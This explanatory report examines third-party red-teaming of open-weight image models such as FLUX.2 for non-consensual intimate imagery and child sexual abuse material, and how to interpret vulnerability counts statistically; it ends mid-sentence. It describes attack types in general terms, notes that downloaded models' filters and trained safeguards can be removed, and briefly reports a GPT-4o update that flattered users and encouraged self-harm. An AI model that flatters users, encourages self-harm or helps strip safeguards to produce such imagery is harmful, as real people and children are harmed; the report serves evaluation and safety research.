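# Third-party testing of open-weight image models for serious harms: what vulnerability counts measure and how to compare them fairly

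## Open-weight image models, the harms tested for, and who does the testing

An image model is a program that makes or alters pictures from written instructions. Some developers keep their image models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, so some first pay an outside firm to try to make it produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. In February 2026, Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, published the fullest comparison of this kind, covering its own models and those of its rivals.

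### From a prompt to a picture

Most current image models work by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to many captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate how to get back to the clean versions. To make a new picture, the software converts the user's text prompt into numbers, starts from pure noise, and uses the model to shift that noise step by step towards an image that fits the prompt. The sample code in *FLUX.2-dev*, Black Forest Labs' public description of an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, runs 50 steps and gives 28 as a good compromise. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce a different picture each time, so a model that turns a request into something harmless on one attempt may not do so on the next.

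Text-to-image generation makes an image from words alone. In image-to-image generation, the user also uploads one or more pictures, and the model keeps parts of them (a face, a pose, a room) while changing the rest. Black Forest Labs (2025) said that FLUX.2 [dev] does both in a single checkpoint (a version of a model saved at one point in its training) and can run on consumer graphics cards. The model can copy a person's appearance from an uploaded picture with no extra training. This lets an advertising studio show the same actor in ten scenes, but it also means that a user who wants a picture of a particular private individual may need only a photograph of them.

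Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see what people do with them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that users can modify the model however they like and that nobody can reliably stop existing copies from circulating. They illustrate the last point with two OpenAI text models. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), an account of its outside tests, Black Forest Labs concedes that others can run open-weight image models without oversight or safeguards, change them, and keep them after the developer has found a fault.

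The same openness helps testers, who can download a rival's model and examine it without asking permission. Comparisons across developers would be much harder to arrange if testers could use each model only under its owner's terms of service.

### The two harms

In tests of image models, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means synthetic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person who has not agreed to them. More broadly, the term also covers real photographs shared without permission. Consent isn't visible in a picture, so testers have to rely on things that are. Black Forest Labs had the labellers for its outside tests consider whether the person in the output was in a state of undress and whether they were still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded images or general knowledge. Under those criteria, an output that can count as NCII when it shows an identifiable person would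 not count if it showed an invented adult.

An image can count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if it shows no identifiable victim. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, uses "AI CSAM" for any image or video of child sexual abuse made wholly or partly with generative AI. British law covers most of it under the older concept of a pseudo-photograph, an image that "appears to be a photograph" however it was made. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM are already offences. The labellers used correspondingly broad criteria, which covered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame, and other sexual, suggestive, abusive or obscene features.

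The final outside test of FLUX.2 [dev] covered only these two harms. Black Forest Labs had chosen the same focus for an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, according to the model card in NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*. Image models can produce many other kinds of objectionable content, but the focus is probably narrow partly because most of that content has lawful commercial uses. For example, Black Forest Labs lets businesses adjust its gore filter, since a horror studio and a children's publisher will want different settings, whereas it is hard to think of a legitimate business need for a looser CSAM filter.

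The other reason is that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, according to Casper and colleagues. This material also harms real children. The UK government notes that offenders make images of children they know or of existing victims, and use AI imagery for grooming and blackmail.

In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as meeting the legal definition of CSAM, 40 percent more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025 (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed...*, 2026). The number of AI-generated videos grew faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). AI material is still a comparatively small part of the CSAM that IWF analysts handle. The figures count only what analysts found and assessed, so they depend on where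 analysts looked as well as on how much exists. They cover only children and so do not measure the amount of adult NCII.

Some children report suspected fakes themselves through Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get intimate images of themselves blocked. It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that these include images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

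### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can intervene in the training data, in further training, in the software around the model, and through its own actions after release. Black Forest Labs does all four. These measures differ greatly in how much of their effect remains once someone else has downloaded the weights.

Developers start by filtering the training data. To remove known abuse images, a developer can compare its files with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that each identify one image. IWF (2025) reported that its list had more than 2.7 million hashes when Black Forest Labs became a member. A hash list catches only images that analysts have already seen, and it doesn't address a model's ability to combine lawful things it learned separately into an unlawful picture. Black Forest Labs gives the risk of such combinations as one reason it also filters out several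 categories of nudity and pornography.

It is uncertain how well data filtering works for image models. Casper and colleagues review research, much of it on language models, suggesting that removing a whole scientific or engineering domain from the training data can leave a lasting gap in a model's abilities, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. It isn't clear whether nudity is more like a whole domain or a simpler tendency in this respect.

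After the main training, developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples, to suppress prohibited concepts. This is called post-training mitigation. Black Forest Labs ran several rounds of it, targeting both text prompts and uploaded images. Like data filtering, it affects the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes its effects. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. People also publish altered versions of released models, known as derivative models, which may not keep the original's safeguards.

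A filter is software, separate from the model, that blocks prompts, uploaded pictures or finished images. Black Forest Labs screens all three on its own hosted service, partly with tools from Hive and Microsoft. For the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev], it supplies filters alongside the weights, and the licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand. The company may also contact known deployers at random to check that they comply. These measures probably do some good among businesses with a reputation to protect. But someone running the model at home can leave the filter out, and Casper and colleagues call disabling such tools trivial for anyone who has the weights.

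After release, Black Forest Labs monitors for misuse, sends takedown requests to services that misuse its models, bans offending accounts, and maintains reporting relationships with the IWF and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Bans apply to the hosted service, and takedowns can make a harmful derivative harder to find, but neither stops someone from running a copy they have already downloaded.

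So a downloader who intends harm faces only the safeguards trained into the weights, and further training can remove those. Since the safeguards are chiefly meant to stop this person, the relevant test is of the weights alone, without filters. Tests with the filters running show how the model behaves in a hosted service or in the hands of a law-abiding deployer.

### Who does the testing

The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce what it should not. They write prompts that request such images openly or in disguise, and run them on the model. People then label the resulting images according to a set of rules. An image that is prohibited under the rules is a violating output, and a prompt that produces one from a given model is a vulnerability of that model. The developer trains the model against what the testers found and sends them a new checkpoint.

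Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes this routine from a testing firm's perspective. Alice's specialists wrote hundreds of prompts by hand for Black Forest Labs, working in bursts before major releases and concentrating on NCII, deepfakes and child safety. Early checkpoints from before the safety training were susceptible, and Black Forest Labs used the findings in retraining.

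Black Forest Labs also ran internal tests, as developers generally do. A developer's staff know what went into each checkpoint and can test it as soon as it exists. But they are evaluating their own work, and may miss the same problems in testing that they missed in training. Alice, which sells outside testing, describes its role as finding the weaknesses that internal tests miss. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound because people who did not build a safeguard have different guesses about how it might fail.

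A third-party evaluation is a test by any organisation other than the developer, whether or not the developer pays for it. Most of what the public knows about FLUX comes from tests that the developer did pay for. For FLUX.2 it hired the firm Cinder, instructed Cinder to run the same evaluation on other companies' models, and published the results itself. Paying for a test doesn't make its findings false, and a developer has good reason to want real faults found before release, when it can still fix them. But the developer also has a say in which models to compare, which harms to count and how much to publish, and those choices matter more once the results become a public claim about competitors. The firm Alice agreed on risk thresholds and content boundaries with its client. Its account of the work is a customer story on a page that invites readers to book a demonstration, and it contains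 no count of vulnerabilities before or after. The account gives a decent idea of how the work proceeds, but very little evidence of how safe the finished model is.

In an independent test, the developer neither pays nor sets the terms. A university group, a public body or a testing firm working at its own expense could run one. For its own benchmark, ViSAFE Bench, Alice ran 1,510 adversarial prompts on 14 image models and judged half of all the outputs unsafe. Alice is only partly independent, however, since it sells its services to companies that make such models. Testing for CSAM is also legally difficult because a successful test may create an illegal image. The UK's 2026 Act empowers ministers to let approved organisations possess image generators built for abuse in order to test them, which suggests that testers can safely do little without permission.

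### The question a comparison raises

Developers compare their models with others' to judge marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available models. If a dozen downloadable models readily comply with a prohibited request, one more that rarely complies may add little risk. A model's violation rate is the number of violating outputs divided by the number of test attempts, and its relative rate is that rate divided by another model's. If one model produces violating outputs on 2 percent of attempts and another on 20 percent, the first has a relative rate of one tenth.

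Black Forest Labs reported over ten times fewer vulnerabilities in its FLUX.2 models than in other popular open-weight models. A gap that large could come from better safeguards, but it could also come from the choice of prompts, the labelling rules, or a model's inability to draw what the tester asked for. Even when an outside tester does the counting, the counts alone don't show which of these explains the gap.

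## The FLUX.2 comparison: what was tested and what was reported

The claim of ten times fewer vulnerabilities rests on tests that the firm Cinder ran before Black Forest Labs released each of its five open-weight FLUX.2 models. Cinder makes a platform for trust and safety teams, which find and deal with abuse on online services. Its co-founder Glen Wise previously worked in threat discovery at Meta, where he met his co-founder Brian Fishman, a counterterrorism expert, according to *Cinder’s Glen Wise on trust and safety threats and holding AI accountable*, a profile on the website of the venture capital firm Accel. Cinder does not appear to have published its own report on the FLUX.2 tests, so every public figure comes from its client, Black Forest Labs. The company published its account in a post on 24 February 2026, which describes the results as early, and in the model cards that accompany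 the downloads.

ActiveFence, which now trades as Alice, tested FLUX models for Black Forest Labs before Cinder did. Grove Ventures (2025) posted news of that engagement on 27 October 2025, about a month before the first FLUX.2 release. Alice reports in its case study that each round of testing found critical risks, and that it stored all the resulting images to compare rounds. The case study does not mention tests of rival models. Cinder's tests are the first for which Black Forest Labs has given numbers.

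### Five models with one ancestor

FLUX.2 [dev] came out in November 2025, and the four smaller [klein] models followed in January 2026. Black Forest Labs' launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), describes [dev] as derived from the FLUX.2 base model and [klein] as "size-distilled" from the same base. Distillation trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger or slower one.

| Model | Parameters | Licence | Filters or manual review |
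|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | Non-commercial | Required |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | 9 billion | Non-commercial | Required |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | 9 billion | Non-commercial | Required |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base | 4 billion | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed | Encouraged |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 4 billion | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed | Encouraged |

Because the five releases share a base model, their low counts are weaker evidence that a method works than five low counts from models that different teams trained separately. If the company filtered nudity out of the base model's training data, all five releases probably inherited any effect of that filtering.

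Each [klein] size has a fast version and a Base version. The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* reported at the launch that the fast 9B model makes a picture in four steps, while the sample code for 4B Base uses 50. The company's documents are slightly inconsistent about how it made the Base versions. In the February post, Black Forest Labs describes all four [klein] models as both size-distilled and step-distilled (trained to need fewer steps). But the model card in its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes that model as undistilled, and specifically as trained without step distillation. Most likely, the Base versions are smaller copies of the original base model that were never step-distilled, and the post did not distinguish between the two kinds of distillation.

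This slip is small, but it matters because Cinder examined models before, during and after both safety fine-tuning and distillation. To tell which process lowered a count, readers need to know which models went through each one. The company also recommends the Base versions for further training by users, and the tests did not cover that training.

### How the tests ran

Testing and training alternated, starting with early checkpoints and ending with an evaluation of the checkpoints the company proposed to release. Cinder ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other firms.

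The tests used text alone, text with one uploaded picture, and text with several uploaded pictures. Tests with several pictures matter because FLUX.2 can draw on up to ten reference pictures at once, which gives a user many more ways to combine a real person's likeness with something else. The attacks included open requests, disguised requests, and attempts to build a prohibited picture out of permitted parts. Black Forest Labs does not state where the uploaded pictures came from or whether the people in them were real.

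Human labellers then sorted the images by the criteria for undress, identifiability, apparent age and sexual content described earlier. They classed images as *potential* NCII or *potential* CSAM because labellers can't rule on whether an image is illegal. The counts therefore depend on how readily they counted doubtful images as violations. A strict team would find more vulnerabilities in every model than a lenient team would. The ratio between two models' counts would stay the same only if doubtful images made up a similar share of each model's violating outputs.

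Labellers also recorded how each model avoided producing a prohibited image, for instance by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture, or obscuring the part that would have broken the rules. Black Forest Labs collected these notes to guide its fine-tuning. A model that draws the requested scene competently but crops it at the shoulders has probably learned a safeguard, while one that produces a garbled image may simply be bad at drawing what the tester asked for. The company has published only the totals, but a breakdown of these methods for its own models and its rivals' would let readers begin to tell the two cases apart.

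### The tenfold claim

In the February post, Black Forest Labs reports that its five models "demonstrated over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models". The [dev] model card, written for the November release, makes the milder claim that [dev] showed "higher resilience" than leading open-weight models, without giving a ratio.

The tenfold sentence could mean that each FLUX.2 model did ten times better than every rival, that each did ten times better than the average rival, or that the five together did ten times better than the rivals together. For example, if three rivals had violation rates of 50, 30 and 10 percent and a FLUX.2 model had a rate of 2.5 percent, the FLUX.2 model would be twelve times better than the rivals' average of 30 percent but only four times better than the best of them. To decide whether a release adds to what is already available, one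 would compare FLUX.2 with the worst rivals, because an abuser would choose those models. Comparing it with the best rival would help show whether Black Forest Labs has better safeguards than its most careful competitor.

A chart accompanying the claim plots each model's violation rate relative to that of Hunyuan Image 3.0, the most vulnerable model tested. The company names no other rival in the text of the post, saying only that the others included models that large technology firms "such as Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance" had recently developed or funded. The chart also shows each model's Elo rating for text-to-image quality, which services calculate from many votes on which of two pictures is better. The ratings are meant to show that poor image quality does not explain the FLUX.2 models' safety results, but they do not cover image editing, which the safety tests also included.

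The chart scales every rate to the worst model's, so it doesn't show how often any model fails. If Hunyuan Image 3.0 produced violating images on 80 percent of attempts, a model with one twentieth of its rate would do so on 4 percent, or about once in 25 attempts. If Hunyuan's rate was 10 percent, that same model's rate would be 0.5 percent, or about once in 200 attempts.

A violation rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a model with less than a tenth of another's rate must fail on less than 10 percent of attempts. If the tenfold lead holds for each of the five FLUX.2 models against at least one rival, all five are below 10 percent on Cinder's prompts. That limit is rather loose, because a user running the model on their own computer can make ten attempts in a few minutes without being banned. The true rates may be far lower, and if they are, the company would gain by publishing them.

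The post's text refers to numbers of vulnerabilities, while the chart shows rates. The two are equivalent only if every model was tested on the same number of prompts, and it seems that not all were. Models or model families that could both generate and edit images were tested with both text and image attacks, and the rest with only one kind. Rates are the fairer measure here, because counts would make a model that cannot edit images look safer just because it was tested with fewer attacks. But each rate still combines NCII with CSAM and, for most models, text attacks with image attacks, so a model with a low combined rate could still fail fairly often on one of these.

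Some outside evidence suggests that the baseline is as poor as the company implies. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The researchers gave each model one undisguised request to undress a person in a picture, using an AI-generated person to limit the harm. Seven models complied. One request per model is too few to measure a violation rate or confirm a tenfold difference, but the result makes it believable that many popular models have almost no resistance to this kind of misuse. If so, a developer that made a serious effort could plausibly end up far ahead of them.

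### The small models and the filters

The [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities of the five. Black Forest Labs considers this important because it expects them to be the models most people run at home. That expectation is reasonable. The 4B Base model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card provides. Hugging Face has shown around 229,000 monthly downloads for that model alone, compared with around 321,000 for [dev], and there are three other [klein] models. The small models may have done best because they are less capable, since a weaker model may fail at prohibited pictures for the same reason it fails at difficult lawful ones.

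The company also reports that later tests with Cinder suggested that "industry-standard moderation practices" could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities. It gives no figure and does not specify which practices Cinder tested. The claim is plausible, because a second layer that checks finished images will catch many that the first layer lets through. But how much this matters depends on who runs the second layer, and Black Forest Labs only encourages users of the 4B models to run one. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a page for developers who use its hosted version, also leaves users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. Black Forest Labs has therefore attached the weakest filtering obligation to its smallest models. Their low counts are a fair argument for doing that, but the result for moderated use is least informative about these models, because they are the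 easiest to run without moderation.

### How much of the lead came from post-training

Black Forest Labs also states that its post-training mitigations reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints of its own models. Percentages near 100 are easier to compare as factors. A 77 percent reduction leaves 23 percent of the original vulnerabilities, a fall by a factor of about 4.3 (1/0.23). A 98 percent reduction leaves 2 percent, a fall by a factor of 50. The share of vulnerabilities remaining is therefore more than ten times larger at the low end of the reported range than at the high end.

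These factors bear on where the lead over rivals came from. The lead is the product of two things, the early checkpoint's advantage over the rival and the improvement from post-training:

*rival's rate ÷ final rate = (rival's rate ÷ early rate) × (early rate ÷ final rate)*

Suppose a rival model produces violating images on 100 of 1,000 prompts and a finished FLUX.2 model does so on 10, a tenfold difference. If post-training had cut the FLUX.2 model's vulnerabilities by 77 percent, the early checkpoint would have failed on about 43 prompts, fewer than half as many as the rival. Something that happened before the measured fine-tuning would then account for part of the lead. If post-training had cut them by 98 percent, the early checkpoint would have failed on 500 prompts, five times as many as the rival, and post-training would account for the entire lead.

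Post-training can explain a tenfold lead by itself only if it reduced vulnerability by at least 90 percent. The company reports reductions of 77 to 98 percent, so before post-training the FLUX.2 models could have been either more or less vulnerable than the models they were compared with. Relating the reductions to the lead would require data for each model. The 77 percent might belong to [dev] and the 98 percent to one of the [klein] models, but the range might instead run across types of attack or across the two harms, and the post doesn't specify.

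If the range runs across models and each model has at least a tenfold lead over the rivals, then the model with the 77 percent reduction must have had an early checkpoint that was already at least 2.3 times less vulnerable than those rivals. Data filtering is the obvious possible explanation. Another is a limited ability to draw the relevant content. The two overlap, since a model that has seen little nudity will be worse at drawing it.

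The answer matters to other developers because a company with a finished model can copy a post-training method in weeks or months, but can't filter the training data without training the model again, which is very expensive for a large model. Rivals have little excuse for not closing the gap in their existing models if most of FLUX.2's lead came from post-training, but if much of it came from the data, the lesson applies mainly to their next models.

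The comparison is harder to interpret because "earlier" is ambiguous. Black Forest Labs ran several rounds of fine-tuning, and an earlier checkpoint could come from before the first round or from between two rounds. If it came from between two rounds, the 77 to 98 percent reduction understates the total effect of post-training. For the [klein] models, distillation may also have taken place between the earlier checkpoint and the final one. A small model trained to imitate a larger one could inherit its safeguards or lose some of them, and it could also lose the ability to draw certain things. The company credits the whole reduction to its mitigations and may well be right, but confirming this would require testing immediately before and after each step.

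### Why the prompt totals differ

Black Forest Labs gives "total prompts n≈2,800" in the [dev] model card for the final evaluation, including the comparison with rival models. The figure is about 3,800 in the February post, where the comparison also covers the four [klein] models. The [klein] card describes the same kind of evaluation in nearly the same words but gives no total.

The two counts are consistent, since the company released four more models between them, but the increase hints at what the totals mean. If Cinder had run one fixed set of prompts on every model, adding models would not have changed the number of prompts. The increase therefore suggests that the total counts each prompt once for every model it was run on. In that case, the extra 1,000 would be about 250 for each [klein] model, and the original 2,800 would be enough for about eleven models at the same rate. This is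 guesswork, since Cinder may have written new prompts for the later releases, tested additional rivals, or both.

A violation rate of 2 percent would represent 76 vulnerabilities if each model faced 3,800 prompts, but only five if each faced 250. With 250 prompts, one more or one fewer vulnerability would change the rate by 0.4 percentage points. Five vulnerabilities spread over NCII and CSAM, and over text and image attacks, would leave about one in each combination. The precision of the tenfold ratio therefore depends on how many prompts each model faced, which the company could easily report.

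### What the company has not published

The most important omission is the absolute violation rates, followed by the number of prompts and violating outputs for each model, broken down by harm (NCII or CSAM) and by attack type (text or image). With these figures, readers could resolve most of the uncertainties above: which rivals the FLUX.2 models beat tenfold, whether they beat them on both harms, and how the reductions from post-training compare with their leads over rival models.

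Black Forest Labs also does not state how many images Cinder generated from each prompt. A model tested four times on a prompt will show more vulnerabilities than one tested once. The company does not give the filter settings either. The later moderation tests imply that Cinder ran the main comparison on FLUX.2 without filters, and fairness would require the same for the rival models, but the company does not confirm that any of them were tested this way. It does not report how often two labellers agreed about the same image, or whether they knew which company's model had made it. A labeller who knows that one of the models belongs to the client might unintentionally judge its borderline images more leniently.

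The prompts are also private, but there is a good reason to withhold them. A published list of requests that succeeded in producing child abuse imagery from downloadable models would show others how to do it, and the developers could not recall the models afterwards. However, secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the final round reused prompts from earlier rounds. Black Forest Labs trained its models against what Cinder found in those rounds, so any reused prompts would have given the FLUX.2 models an advantage over rivals that had no such training. The company could rule this out by stating that the final prompts were new, without revealing any of them.

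The same defence does not cover the counts, because knowing that a model failed on 12 of 300 prompts would not help anyone make it fail. The company may have withheld them for commercial reasons, since even a very low absolute failure rate looks bad when the subject is child abuse imagery, and a ratio to a competitor is more flattering. Some detail may also be missing simply because the company was writing a blog post. The post still contains much more information about the testing than the earlier customer story, including the kinds of attack, the labelling criteria and the comparison with rival models.

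## What a vulnerability count measures

Even a complete vulnerability count would need interpreting, because it depends on which prompts the tester runs, how many images they generate from each one, who labels the images, and what the labelling rules prohibit. Changing any of these can change the same model's count, which also varies somewhat by chance.

### Rates, prompts and attempts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a text model's attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful, as an estimate of a probability that the tester can't observe directly. The same reasoning applies to image models. The tester has to specify a population of harmful requests, the criteria for success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the model's settings and the attacker's resources. The success rate then estimates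 the probability that a request drawn from that population succeeds under those conditions. In practice, the tester uses a limited set of prompts to represent the population and relies on a fallible judge to decide whether the criteria are met.

The estimate for an image model is the violation rate, which is the number of violating outputs divided by the number of test attempts. An attempt is one run of the model on one prompt and any pictures uploaded with it.

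A vulnerability is a prompt that produces at least one violating image. The number of vulnerabilities equals the number of violating images if the tester generates one image per prompt, but the two can differ widely otherwise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of methods for making a model unlearn nudity, generated 20 images from each of 100 prompts and reported the share of the 2,000 images that showed nudity. Suppose that share was 10 percent, or 200 images. Ten prompts might have produced nudity all 20 times, or all 100 prompts might have produced it twice each. The violation rate is 10 percent either way, but the model has 10 vulnerabilities in the first case and 100 in the second. A developer could probably train away ten prompts that always produce nudity. If every prompt produces it occasionally, the weakness is more general, and a test with one image per prompt would miss most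 of the vulnerabilities.

The choice of prompts also has a large effect. *InGuard* (2026) tested several sets of pornographic prompts on FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base, with one image per prompt and an automatic annotator. The annotator flagged 52.78 percent of the images from one set and 30.50 percent of those from another. The prompts in the higher-scoring set had been tuned against older models from a different family, so the result partly reflects how well that tuning carried over. Another set included only prompts that had already produced unsafe images, which raises its rate. These rates don't contradict the much lower ones that Black Forest Labs implies for its FLUX.2 models, because *InGuard* counted pornography in general, whereas Cinder's labellers would not have counted a sexual image of an invented adult as NCII.

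A relative rate (one model's rate divided by another's) doesn't show how high either rate is. When one model's rate is ten times another's, the safer model produces 450 fewer violating images per 1,000 attempts if the rates are 50 and 5 percent, but only 9 fewer if they are 1 and 0.1 percent.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses both relative and absolute rates to grade text models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) divides each system's violation rate by that of a fixed reference system. A system with at most half the reference rate is graded Very Good, and one with at least three times the reference rate is graded Poor. The top grade, Excellent, requires an absolute rate of 0.1 percent or less, so no system can earn it just by doing better than a weak reference. The reference is the second-best of the smaller systems on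 ordinary, undisguised requests. Black Forest Labs instead divided by the rate of the worst model, which guarantees that every other model on the chart looks better than the reference.

### Sampling error

A tester who wrote a fresh set of similar prompts would get a slightly different count. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. For a ratio of two rates, statisticians work with its natural logarithm, whose standard error is approximately

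*√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of violating outputs from the two models, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of attempts. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 and raising *e* to the result gives a factor. The interval runs from the ratio divided by that factor to the ratio multiplied by it.

In an invented example, a tester makes 380 attempts on each of two models and gets 40 violating outputs from one and 4 from the other. The ratio is 10, and the standard error of its logarithm is about 0.52. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by the resulting factor of about 2.8 gives a 95% interval from about 3.6 to 28. With 3,800 attempts per model and counts of 400 and 40, the ratio is still 10, but the interval narrows to about 7.2 to 13.8. Only the larger test can rule out a fourfold difference between the models.

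Most of the uncertainty comes from the safer model. In the smaller test, the term for its four violations is 1/4, and the total under the square root is about 0.27. A tester with a limited budget should therefore use any extra attempts on the safer model. If the tester kept the worse model at 380 attempts and raised the safer one to 3,800, and each produced 40 violations, the interval would be about 6.5 to 15.3. That is nearly as narrow as the interval from the larger test, but it takes 4,180 attempts instead of 7,600.

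The formula is undefined when a model produces no violating outputs, because it requires dividing 1 by 0. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate instead. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no violations in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. Zero violations in 380 attempts are therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.8 percent, and a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a violation to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

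This makes the top MLCommons grade less demanding than it looks. Maple and colleagues tested each system on a baseline of 264 unaltered prompts. One violation would be a rate of 0.38 percent, so a system must have none to meet the 0.1 percent threshold. But by the rule of three, zero violations in 264 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.1 percent, eleven times the threshold.

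Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. Attempts that use the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 2,000 images from 100 prompts provide less information than 2,000 from 2,000 prompts. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of images per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between images from the same prompt. With 20 images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and the 2,000 images are equivalent to about 190 independent attempts. Adding prompts therefore generally improves the precision of an average rate more than generating more images per prompt does.

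Choosing the worst model as the reference also introduces a slight bias. The worst measured rate is often partly due to chance, so the model's true rate tends to be somewhat lower, and ratios against it come out somewhat too large. The bias is negligible with thousands of attempts per model but could matter with a few hundred, and the FLUX.2 prompt totals may have allowed only that many.

A narrow interval protects only against bad luck in sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with validity, or whether the test measures what it claims to measure. Red-teamers also don't draw their prompts at random from everything abusers might type, so the interval shows only how much the result might change if the same team wrote more prompts of the same sort, and real users may behave quite differently.

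### Repeated tries

A violation rate describes a single attempt, but someone determined to get a prohibited image can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

Applied to two models with rates of 10 and 1 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Model with a 10 percent rate | Model with a 1 percent rate | Ratio |
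|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 1 percent | 10 |
| 10 | 65 percent | 9.6 percent | 6.8 |
| 100 | Nearly 100 percent | 63 percent | 1.6 |

A tenfold gap for a casual user therefore shrinks to less than twofold for someone who makes 100 attempts. But that person still needs, on average, 10 attempts to get the first violating image from the worse model and 100 from the better one. The extra 90 attempts are a real obstacle on a hosted service, which can ban the user, but a much smaller one on a home computer.

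Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, observed a similar effect in a text model. They gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 50 harmful requests without disguising them. With one response per request, the model gave no harmful answers. When they generated 100 responses per request at an ordinary randomness setting, the strictest of their three automatic judges found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of only about 0.7 percent per attempt would produce that result. At that rate, a test with one attempt at each of 50 requests would find no harmful answers about 70 percent of the time. A small test can therefore correctly report no harmful answers and still give little reassurance about users who try repeatedly.

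The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Because prompts differ in difficulty, repetition is less effective than the formula implies. Suppose half of the prompts succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do. The average rate is 1 percent, but after 100 attempts per prompt only about 43 percent of the prompts will have succeeded, not the 63 percent the formula gives. If a few prompts always work and the rest never do, repetition adds nothing. It also adds nothing if the user keeps the same starting noise and settings, because the model then produces practically the same image.

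Users can also reword a request after seeing what the model did with the last one, so their chance of success may rise with each attempt. Neither the formula nor a test that runs a fixed list of prompts accounts for this.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on text models at a range of randomness settings. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. These results suggest that two models with the same single-attempt rate could differ considerably in how well they resist repeated attempts.

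Testers can address this by generating several images from each prompt and plotting the share of prompts that have produced at least one failure after one attempt, after ten, and so on. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of curve for text models.

### Labelling by people

All of these calculations assume the labels are correct. For NCII and CSAM, labellers have to judge age, identity and nudity from a picture, and any of these can be unclear.

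A synthetic person has no date of birth, so the labeller can only judge how old the figure looks and can't verify the answer. Identity is easier to judge in image-to-image tests, where the labeller can compare the output with the uploaded picture. When the prompt is only text, the labeller has to recognise the person, and one who has never seen an actor may pass an image that the actor's fans would recognise. Labellers also have to decide whether sheer fabric, swimwear and awkwardly cropped pictures count as nudity.

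Researchers measure agreement between labellers with statistics such as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For nudity labels on generated images, *RISE* (2026) reports kappas of 0.46 to 0.57, describes this agreement as moderate, and attributes the disagreement to real ambiguity in borderline cases. The labellers were members of the research team, who presumably understood the rules well, so hired labellers may not do better without careful training. Agreement also varied with the system that made the images. If one model produces more borderline images than another, its nudity rate will depend more on who labels them.

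Labellers can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons. Maple and colleagues had nine people judge the same 40 responses from text models. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for its two component judgements. One person then labelled the remaining 819 responses, so most of the reference labels reflect only that person's judgement. In an image test, two labellers might both pass a picture, one because she considers the person clothed and the other because he doesn't recognise the face. Their disagreement wouldn't change the violation rate, but it would give the developer contradictory advice about what the model had done right.

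Labelling errors affect a ratio in a fairly predictable way. If labellers catch a share *c* of violating images and wrongly flag a share *f* of harmless ones, then

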